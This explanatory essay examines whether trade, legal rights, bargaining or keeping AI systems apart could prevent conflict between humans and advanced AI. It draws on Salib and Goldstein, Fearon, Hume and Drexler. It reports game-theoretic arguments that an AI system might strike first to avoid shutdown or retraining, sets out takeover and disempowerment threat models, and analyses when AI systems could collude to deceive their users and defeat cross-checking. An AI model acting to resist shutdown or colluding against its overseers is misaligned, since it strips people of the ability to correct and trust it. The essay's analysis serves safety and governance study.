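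The chapter attributes humanity's treatment of animals to the lack of any voluntary framework between species. This example also shows that the argument assumes each party can refuse a deal and enforce its refusal, since voluntary rules protect those who can. Animals cannot do this, and AI systems, as their owners' property, currently have no right to.

### From a war game to a trading game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They assume that the systems' goals differ somewhat from their owners' and that either side could win a fight.

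Under current law, a company may delete or retrain its AI system whenever it likes. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that can reason strategically will expect this, which gives it a reason to act first. The company gains from shutting the system down, but most of the risk of retaliation falls on others.

Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and an AI system each choose to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking covers shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI system, it covers anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. Ignoring the other side means leaving it alone. In each pair of payoffs, the humans' payoff is listed first.

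| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. This result depends on the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including some in which peace is easier to reach. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

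Threatening the AI system with penalties does little good, because it already expects to be shut down. Basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, work better but not reliably. Suppose humans exploit the system instead of attacking it, and the law limits how badly they may treat it. If the system obeys, it gets 1,500 instead of 0, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The system prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000.

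Oddly, this peace would end if humans stopped exploiting the AI system, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by living alongside them. The peace is also fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would work. The system would need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans would need more than 3,000 to be content with exploiting it, but there would be only 3,999 to share. The system also has reason to doubt that the humans will keep their word, since everything it gains comes from them.

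Salib and Goldstein think the two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, a company might give an AI system computing time to use as it wishes in return for a vaccine design. Without a contract, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If the victim can sue, the court makes the cheat pay, and both end up with 2 after legal costs. Each side then does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does.

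A payoff of 3 from one trade is much less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while the parties can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

For this to work, AI systems would also need the right to sue people who damage them and the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could take their earnings. Salib and Goldstein would not give them rights to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because each could quickly or secretly shift the balance of power. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking rules. Corporations already have this combination of rights and duties.

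### How much trade is enough?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would in general just mean more rounds. It actually sets a limit. With δ again as the chance of another round, expected earnings are 3/(1−δ), so trading beats attacking a peaceful partner only when

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5,000, that is, when δ ≥ 0.9994.

At δ = 0.999, peaceful trade is worth only 3,000, and allowing for more rounds doesn't help. The requirement is less demanding than it looks if trades are frequent. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that trade will end for good, so the two sides can expect ten years of it. They need about 167 trades of this size a year. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only two years of trade and need about 834 trades a year.

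Only future trade counts, so two parties that had already traded 10,000 times would still gain by attacking if they expected fewer than 1,667 further trades. The model also keeps the prize for attacking fixed at 5,000, although trade makes both sides richer and so gives an attacker more to seize.

Even when trade is valuable enough, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a party that trades peacefully with an attacker gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth V and the other side will choose it with probability p, trading is the better choice when

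pV ≥ 5,000p + 1,000(1−p), that is, when p ≥ 1,000/(V−4,000).

At 1,667 rounds, each side has to be almost certain that the other is peaceful. The required probability drops to 50% at 2,000 rounds and 20% at 3,000. As in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, doubt about the partner can prevent cooperation that would benefit both. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would be giving up the chance to exploit weak systems, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable. The judges would still be human, though, so AI systems would have to trust courts run by the other side.

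The two sides also need something to sell each other. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still find work if AI systems became better at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she hires an accountant for $300 because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. In the same way, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable tasks. But if the system were short of energy, which people need to survive, it would do better to take the energy. They also accept that trade offers no protection against an AI system so powerful that it could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

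In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they say these rights should reduce the danger for the same reason they do within economies and between countries. The evidence they cite is encouraging but mixed in quality. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But peaceful neighbours may simply trade more. A randomised trial that avoids this problem found that Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace, although this does not show that trade reduces violence.

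The forum post *AI Co-operation and AI Alignment* offers a more modest version of the same hope. Its author was struck by a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents with different tasks worked together without being told to. The author asks whether AI systems could learn to cooperate with people too, and hopes they would acquire the habit while humans can still threaten them and keep enough of it once humans no longer can. The author is unsure why much stronger systems would keep it.

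### Designing for cooperation

A right to make contracts is of little use to a system that cannot tell what its partner wants or show that it will keep its word. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research programme on such abilities, to help people and machines find ways to make each other better off, including when their interests partly conflict. It identifies four things that cooperation needs, and a self-driving car illustrates all of them.

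The car needs understanding to judge, for instance, whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It needs communication to warn the cars behind about debris on the road. It needs commitment when it has to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, because another driver may be willing to make room only if the car can commit to moving on through that driver's lane. Institutions such as a well-designed congestion charge could help all the drivers.

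Dafoe and colleagues warn that the abilities that help AI systems cooperate can also be used to exclude or coerce others. A car that can credibly promise to move on could also credibly threaten not to brake. Making AI systems better at cooperating may therefore make some of them better at coercion, unless the rules limit what they can commit to.

Trivedi and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, think this kind of research still plays only a marginal role in how companies build their main models. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, adjust it with a fixed measure of what people like and test it on fixed questions. None of these reacts to what the model does. Trivedi and colleagues call the approach solipsistic because it treats other people and systems as a fixed part of the environment. They expect that even an extremely capable system built this way would be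 unlikely to cooperate. They use "cooperation" more broadly than usual, to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition.

They cite a related argument that James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas made in *Science* in 2026. Evans and colleagues expect future leaps in intelligence to come from societies of interacting agents rather than one isolated machine. In that case, researchers would have to align each AI system with its own user and also design the institutions that govern how the systems deal with one another.

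### When better training makes things worse

As an example, Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation agents have learned to make phantom bookings to guarantee their users a table, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people are unable to eat out while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants, although each agent has done what its developer trained it to do.

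Suppose, for example, that the city has tables for half of the people who want one. In the past, each person sent one booking request, so half the requests succeeded. An agent trained on those records would conclude that sending two requests gives a 75% chance of getting at least one table. But if every agent sends two, only a quarter of requests succeed, because the number of tables hasn't changed. The chance of getting at least one is then 1 − 0.75², or 44%.

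| Requests per person | Chance of a table according to past records | Chance once everyone does the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 44% |
| 3 | 88% | 42% |

The missing tables stand empty, reserved for people who also got a table elsewhere.

Trivedi and colleagues say a system has the self-undermining property when the change in behaviour that most improves its performance on past data makes it perform worse in use. They prove that this happens when other parties adapt in their own interest, the patterns in the past data depended on those parties not adapting, and the adaptation harms the system more than the change directly helps it. The effect may be larger for more capable systems, because they exploit patterns more thoroughly and so give others more reason to adapt. The proof doesn't show how often these conditions hold. For that, Trivedi and colleagues rely on examples,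 such as the long contest between search engines and websites that try to manipulate their rankings.

People may also adapt by losing skills. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hospital where AI annotates the scans. Junior radiologists learn from its annotations, senior ones lose practice, and both become worse at spotting its errors. If the system then learns from the doctors' approval, its mistakes become harder to correct. This scenario is hypothetical, but Dahmani and Bohbot found that habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way.

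One objection is that a more capable system might predict how everyone will respond. Trivedi and colleagues answer that no past data describe a world that already contains the new system, and that people also react to predictions about them. Even a correct prediction would not give those affected a chance to contest the decision. This last point seems stronger than the others, at least in simple cases, because designers can sometimes predict how people will respond. The designers of a reservation agent, for example, could have guessed that restaurants would overbook.

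They might have released it anyway. If everyone else sends two requests, a diner who goes back to sending one has a 25% chance of a table, while a diner who sends three has a 58% chance. An agent that trained against responsive rivals could therefore learn to send even more requests. A rule that changes the incentives, such as a deposit on every booking, would help. Trivedi and colleagues call for such rules and for tests in which the other parties adapt. They also want developers to check whether people keep the skills they need to overrule the system.

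### One system or many

One objection is that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many. Multiple systems can collude, get stuck or undercut each other's standards, and they are harder to oversee. Trivedi and colleagues agree that these failures happen and that having many systems doesn't guarantee good results. But they think the comparison is unfair because it sets a well-designed single system against many poorly understood ones. Even a single system would have to deal with people, institutions and simpler algorithms, all of which would respond to it, whether its designers plan for those responses or discover them after deployment.

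The objection also relies on oversight, and Trivedi and colleagues point out that regulation is itself a tool for managing many actors with different interests. They also argue that a single system is a single point of failure. If its values are slightly wrong, or the world changes in a way its training did not cover, no other system can expose the mistake or take over. They cite the internet, immune systems and ecosystems as examples of networks that survive the failure of some of their parts.

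That last argument holds only to the extent that the parts fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot.

### What AI deployment lacks by default

The conditions in the table come from evidence about humans. Several of the contrasts draw on Trivedi and colleagues, and the rows on sanctions and promises follow Salib and Goldstein's account of current law. Companies and governments could change most of these defaults.

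| Condition | Among people | AI deployment by default |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring contact | Neighbours and trading partners expect to meet again | An instance may stop when its task ends, although the company behind it carries on |
| Recognisable partners | Names, faces and registered firms are hard to change | Companies can rename, copy or retrain a system, and many of its dealings are anonymous |
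| Memory of conduct | People remember how others behaved and tell their friends | An instance remembers only what someone stores for it, and a new version may behave differently from the old one |
| Sanctions | Offenders lose money, work or freedom | The system has no property to lose, so any penalty falls on its owner, if anyone can trace the owner |
| Enforceable promises | Courts enforce contracts | The system cannot make a contract of its own, and its owner can cancel any deal it strikes |
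| Mutual need | People specialise and depend on each other's work | The system needs chips, power and maintenance, but its owner provides them whether or not it treats others well |
| Time to correct errors | Habits and laws change over months or years, and so do most of the things they govern | Developers can change a system within days, while the people and institutions around it still need months or years |
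| A voice for those affected | Villagers help to write the rules for their forest, and citizens can vote | Developers and customers decide what the system does, and other people affected by it usually have no say |

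## The view that it fails when one side is much stronger

Courts, reputations and rival systems restrain a party only if someone can punish it for cheating. The evidence on human cooperation comes mostly from parties that are roughly similar in strength and need one another. Both conditions may be absent between people and very capable AI systems, or between weak AI systems and strong ones.

David Hume raised this worry in *Of Justice*, part of a 1751 book on morals. He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought that common humanity would oblige people to treat the creatures gently, but that people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as people let them. In his view, people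 accept rules of property because the rules are useful to them, and the stronger side would gain nothing from following such rules with the creatures.

Hume also thought that justice depends on people needing each other. If each person could survive and have children alone, nobody would have a reason to respect anyone else's claims. In his account, rules begin within families, then spread between families and later between societies as they find it useful to deal with each other.

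He thought animals were already in the position of his imaginary creatures. He also wrote that European colonists had felt so superior to the peoples they conquered that they abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. So the weak cannot rely even on the gentle treatment he expected them to receive.

### What the weaker side can keep

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, provides a model that can put numbers on Hume's argument, though Fearon did not have Hume in mind. Two parties, A and B, have to divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and each side loses c in the fighting. Fighting is therefore worth p − c to A on average and 1 − p − c to B. Neither will accept less than that in a peaceful deal, so B's share must be at least 1 − p − c and at most 1 − p + c. Because fighting is wasteful,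 there is always some division that both prefer to war.

| A's chance of winning (p) | Cost of fighting to A (c) | What A expects from fighting | Most that B can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

In the second row the two sides can still make peace, but B gets almost nothing from it. The last row shows how a higher c could help B. Fearon measures the cost of fighting relative to what a side stands to gain, so c is high if A cares little about the prize. It is also high if A would lose a valuable trading partner by fighting, which is roughly how the trade that Salib and Goldstein propose would protect people.

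Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the bargaining model to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. He leaves out much stronger ones because conflict harms the strong side less and less as the gap widens, and bargaining models don't describe people stepping on ant-hills. He thinks war is a serious risk even between near equals, partly because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides may disagree about their chances of winning. Fearon's example shows why such disagreement matters. Two sides can divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each side at least $30 is acceptable to both. But if each side is sure it would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both.

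### Why the stronger side cannot simply promise restraint

War can also break out when both sides agree about p but expect it to change. Suppose A and B divide 1 in every round and the chance of another round, δ, is 0.9, so they can expect ten rounds. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on, and fighting it lowers each side's total payoff by 0.5. At even odds, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to each. An equal split in every round is worth 5 to each, so both should prefer it.

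Now suppose A's chance of victory rises to 90% after the current round and stays there. Fighting would then be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 to B, so A could cut B's share to 0.05 a round and B could do no better than accept. Even if A hands over everything in the current round, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 to B, which is less than the 4.5 that attacking now is worth.

This is a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot credibly promise not to exploit a later advantage. A may be sincere about the equal split, but it will have a reason to ask for more once it is stronger, and no court can hold it to its word. Fearon points out that even if B does not fear an attack, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger.

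With these numbers, B should attack if it expects A's chance of victory to rise above about 56%. If δ is 0.99, the limit is about 50.5%, because a longer future gives B more to lose. Tit for tat cannot sustain the deal either, however long the parties expect to be neighbours, because a party that has been destroyed cannot retaliate. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight it out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

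People would be in B's position if they expected AI systems to overtake them, and both sides would then have a further reason to strike first. Goldstein adds that some of the most likely bargains would shift the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and people become weaker if they let the system improve itself. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism when states bargain over anything that affects their future strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

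A slower shift is less likely to start a war. If A's chance of victory rises from 50% to 90% by five percentage points a round, B never gains by attacking, provided A gives B a large enough share of the proceeds. By the same calculation, A has to give B 90% in the first round and 55% in the last round of the rise. After that, B gets 5% a round. So a gradual shift can avoid war and still leave the weaker side with very little, and generous treatment during the shift doesn't predict the final terms.

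### Comparative advantage and its limits

A separate question is whether people would have anything to sell. Economists usually answer that they would, because of comparative advantage, which is also why it was worthwhile for Salib and Goldstein's tax lawyer to hire an accountant for work she could do herself.

Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can manage one design or one repair. The system gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, but the person gives up only one. If the system gives the person five designs for a repair, the person gets five for an hour's work instead of one, and the system has five more than if it had done the repair itself. Both gain, although the system is 100 times faster at repairs.

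With the same numbers, the person's wage has a ceiling. The system won't give more than 10 designs for a repair it could do itself in 36 seconds. If an hour of its time is worth $100, the person can earn at most $1 an hour. If cheaper chips lower the value of that hour to $10, the ceiling drops to 10 cents. The person could still buy as many designs as before, but only a tenth as much food unless food became cheaper too.

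Writers who disagree about the future of work tend to agree that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees enough jobs or pay above any particular level. *AGI will not make labor worthless* expects human work to keep its value, but concedes that comparative advantage only guarantees people something to do, which may not earn them enough to eat. They disagree about how scarce computing power will be and how much people will still want to buy from other people. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to live on, and a two in three chance that they will within 100.

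Barnett says people could avoid starving by living on dividends, government payments or charity. *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that people own AI systems, whereas horses never owned engines. But then people's safety depends on their property, and the argument from comparative advantage assumes that property is secure. Suppose the system gains five designs an hour by trading with a person, but could produce 50 an hour with the land and energy that keep the person alive. A purely self-interested system would keep trading only if its losses from seizing them exceeded 45 designs an hour.

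### Ants and orangutans

People who expect AI systems to ignore or remove humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) argues that they mistake the reason, which is that people can't tell ants what they want or what they would pay for it. An ant may not even have the memory and stable identity to keep a promise for five minutes. If trade were possible, ants could clean the insides of pipes, keep other insects off crops and carry glue into cracks. Grace guesses that $5 a day would pay for a million ants, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. People couldn't get much of this work by force, since all they can take from ants is dirt and a few crumbs.

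Grace thinks the comparison fails on the most important point, because AI systems can talk to people. Her point about memory still applies, but with the roles reversed, because an AI instance that stops when its task ends may be the party that cannot keep a promise.

She admits that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people, though perhaps not until long after the systems become very powerful. Communication also makes threats possible, which is a harder problem. One deal she would offer the ants is that people won't kill them if they go elsewhere. Ants that accepted would be better off than if they were killed, but they would survive only because people allowed it, like Hume's creatures. Even when two sides can communicate, the terms of a bargain depend on what each can do without one.

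A critic of *Gaming the Future* compared people with orangutans. Voluntary dealings have worked well for humans but not for orangutans, who contribute nothing to the human economy even though they are specialised in things that humans are not. The critic expects people to end up in the same position among superintelligent AI systems, which would take whatever the rules allowed. A company can already buy a forest from its legal owner and replace it with oil palms without breaking any rules, because the orangutans who live there have no say in the sale.

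In their book, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann reply that people, unlike orangutans, can help set the rules before the stronger party arrives. This difference is real but doesn't fully answer the critic, who also points out that people can consent to deals that are bad for them. A system that understood human mistakes well enough could offer trades that people would accept and later regret. To block those trades, someone would have to define what is good for people, which the three had hoped to avoid by relying on consent.

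### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose influence without facing an opponent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. People have some direct control as voters and consumers. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not they can vote.

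If AI systems do people's work better or more cheaply, firms and ministries have a reason to replace people with them, and each replacement gives them less reason to care what people want. This can happen without any AI system deceiving or attacking anyone. When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others, since whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

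States that get most of their revenue from oil are a rough comparison, because they need their citizens' work and taxes less than other states do. Many political scientists think that oil makes governments less accountable, though others dispute how general the effect is. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. Institutions can apparently survive when a government comes to need its citizens less, at least when the people who run those institutions still have to live among the citizens.

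*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that people who still have votes and property will fail to use them in time. Retired people show that a group can do well even when its work isn't needed. They vote, own property and have younger relatives, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would not have that last motive, since they don't expect to become human.

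### What might protect the weaker side

One reply is that the law already protects people who could not protect themselves. A tenant can take a large landlord to court and win. The tenant wins because the state is stronger than the landlord and answers to a public that includes many tenants. This is consistent with Hume's argument, since the tenant relies on a party stronger than the landlord. The law would protect people from AI systems for as long as people, or AI systems loyal to them, could enforce a judgment.

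Hume himself discussed how women gained rights despite being weaker than men. He thought that men, if they stayed united, had enough physical force to deny women all property, as they did in many countries, but that women could commonly break up the alliance, largely through charm. Whatever the reason, their success suggests that a weak group can do well by finding allies among the strong.

Compassion can protect the weak too. Many countries punish cruelty to animals, who cannot retaliate. The same countries allow factory farming, so compassion seems to count for less when it is expensive. If AI systems cared about people enough to give up a lot for them, people would be safe because of the systems' goals, not because of the benefits of cooperation.

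A more ambitious reply is that several strong parties could hold each other in check. For example, suppose there are ten equally strong AI systems, and each could defeat humanity with 99% probability while losing the equivalent of 1% of what is in dispute. If the other nine would defend people, an attacker's chance of winning might be only 10%. People could then keep as much as 91% of what is in dispute instead of 2%.

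The other nine need a reason to help, though. They might fear that a system that seizes human property will take theirs next. But if they can draw a clear line between themselves and people, they could agree to share what they take and leave each other alone. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European rivals agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Rivalry among strong states helped weaker ones only where the strong had a use for them. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it gave up a great deal of land to both.

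The remaining hope is that people can make binding agreements with AI systems while people are still strong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a similar problem between countries: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first. A public promise puts its reputation at stake, but a bad reputation does little harm to a country that no longer needs others. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. Even a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once it is dominant.

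They see more promise in a deposit that a country forfeits if it breaks its word. In the earlier example, once A is stronger, it can take 0.95 a round instead of 0.5, a gain of 4.5 over ten expected rounds. The deposit would have to be worth more than that, which is almost half of everything at stake, and someone A could not overpower would have to hold it.

Another option is to make the harmful act impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to make refusal reliable. Rivals would also need proof that no secret systems existed, and the same limits would have to apply to any successors the systems helped to build.

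Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, and it might need to last only until the rivals caught up. But people could not count on catching up with AI systems that kept improving.

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities is similar because it would limit the shift in power instead of relying on restraint afterwards. People would have to impose the cap while they still could, and rival developers would each have a reason to exceed it.

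## The view that AI systems should be kept apart

Those who want to keep AI systems apart worry that the systems will cooperate too readily, at people's expense. If ten strong AI systems could agree to divide up what people own, for example, people might be safer if the ten could not make agreements at all. Supporters of this view want each system to be independent enough to catch the others' mistakes and unable to count on the others to stay silent. Social science gives them some support, since people do better at some tasks when they work separately, and some agreements harm everyone outside them.

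### Independent judges

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet showed that if judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that their majority is right approaches 100% as judges are added. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if each judge is right only 30% of the time, a majority of eleven is right in just 8% of cases.

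The theorem depends on independence, and putting the judges in separate rooms does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same misleading witness or learned the same method. For example, if each judge is right 80% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, and the evidence is sound in five cases out of six, then each judge is right 70% of the time overall. But the majority is right less often than it would be if the judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent.

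| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared evidence | Identical judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% | 70% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 70% |

When everyone relies on the same evidence, even a huge majority is right only about as often as that evidence is sound. Separating AI systems works best when the systems also differ, because copies of one model share their training and are probably closer to the last column than to the first, even when carefully separated.

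### Hearing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question.

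Seeing other answers brought the students' guesses closer together but did not make the group as a whole significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of guesses, yet the students became more confident. Anyone who consulted such a group would find twelve people in near agreement and could easily trust them too much.

The students themselves probably gained from looking. The average squared error of individual guesses equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the guesses. If the truth is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12, their average is 9. The average individual squared error is 10, which is the group's squared error of 1 plus the variance of 9. If both then switch to 9, the average individual squared error falls to 1, but the group's stays at 1. Because the guesses no longer differ, an outsider has no sign that they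 might be wrong.

Other findings are more favourable to social influence. Even in the Zurich experiment the group's error fell slightly, and the harm was smaller on easier questions. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which feedback improved accuracy, and Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, also report improvements. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the first guesses are distributed. Overall, the evidence supports collecting answers separately before anyone shares them, but only weakly supports never sharing them.

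### Partly connected groups

Contact can also narrow the search for new ideas. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), groups of six students in Montpellier combined ingredients to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths. To get beyond the third step, a group had to combine the third ingredient from each path.

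In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 trials. The other twelve groups each worked as three pairs. For the first 36 trials, each player saw only their partner's results, and after that players occasionally visited another pair.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
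| Reached the third step on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Reached both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups did better at first, but their members soon copied whoever was ahead, and each group got stuck on one path. All seven partly connected groups that reached the third step on both paths then combined the two.

Derex and Boyd designed the task so that combining paths was essential. They mention an earlier experiment in which well-connected groups did better at a search where players could jump to any point at any time. They also warn that small isolated groups outside the laboratory may lose skills. In their own experiment, no pairs stayed isolated throughout and the breakthroughs came after contact, so it supports only partial separation. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, likewise found that an intermediate level of fragmentation was best.

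The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, may be a real example. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study in which they used 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew all of them. Their knowledge is spread across camps that are only occasionally in contact.

### Why rivals may not agree on prices

Separation can also protect outsiders. Suppose two shops buy lamps for $4 each and have 100 potential customers between them. If both charge $6, everyone buys and each shop earns $100. If both charge $8, only 60 people buy, but each shop earns $120. A shop that charges $6 while its rival charges $8 gets all the customers and earns $200. The shops face a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers are better off when both defect by charging $6. If the shops agree to charge $8, they gain $40 between them, while the 60 remaining buyers pay $120 more in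 total and 40 people go without a lamp.

This is why competition law in most countries bars rivals from agreeing on prices. It mainly targets the agreement because a court can prove a deal more easily than it can work out what each price should have been. Many authorities also restrict the exchange of pricing plans, since firms that know each other's intentions can coordinate without a formal deal. Many also reduce or cancel the fine for the first firm to confess, which gives each member of a cartel a reason to betray the others. But rivals may still trade with each other and agree on technical standards, because the law keeps them apart only where their cooperation would mainly hurt others.

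### Making collusion hard

The engineer Eric Drexler applies similar reasoning to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He asks whether people could get reliable answers from untrusted AI systems far more capable than themselves. A common objection is that the systems would collude to deceive their users, so using one to check another would achieve nothing. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances that designers can choose. He repeats the argument, with later comments, in his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

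| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Practical reason to choose the harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| A few colluders are enough | One defector can expose the rest | Any critic can point out a bad answer |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Proposing and criticising are different jobs |
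| Free communication | A few fixed channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | A fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives stable results |
| Everyone knows the situation | Nobody shares a full picture of it | Each system needs only the information for its own task |

Many of the conditions in the first column also help people and states cooperate. Drexler would remove these conditions when cooperation among AI systems is unwelcome, and he thinks developers already have practical reasons to do so.

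A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose some AI systems can share a prize of 20 if all of them deceive their users, and a system that reports the plan gets 1. If one reports, those that joined get nothing. With two systems, each can hope for 10, so joining pays if the chance that the other joins is at least 10%. With ten, each can hope for only 2, and all nine others have to join. If they decide independently, each must be likely to join with probability p, where

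2p⁹ ≥ 1, that is, p ≥ 93%.

If the other nine are copies that will all make the same choice, a 50% chance that they join is enough. This is one reason Drexler wants the systems to be diverse.

Critics reply that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain, even if they had different goals, since even rivals can prefer half of a prize to none. Drexler considers it unfounded to assume that collusion is inevitable. Neither side has proved its case, but the example suggests that the size of the prize matters. If the prize is 2,000 instead of 20, ten independent systems need only a 56% chance that each of the others will join. The reward for reporting has to grow with the prize, which may be impossible if the prize is control over everything people own.

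### How cooperation can favour AI systems over people

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that the usual routes to cooperation may lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and exclude people. He makes this argument most fully in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, also discusses it, and *Cooperation*, on the AI Safety Book website, summarises how some of the routes can backfire.

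Reciprocity gives an agent reason to prefer partners who can return a favour quickly. An agent that runs for an hour could exchange 60 favours with a system that responds within a minute, but it would get nothing back from a person who replies the next day. Hendrycks also doubts that people would have much to offer far more capable systems, as does the critic who compared people with orangutans.

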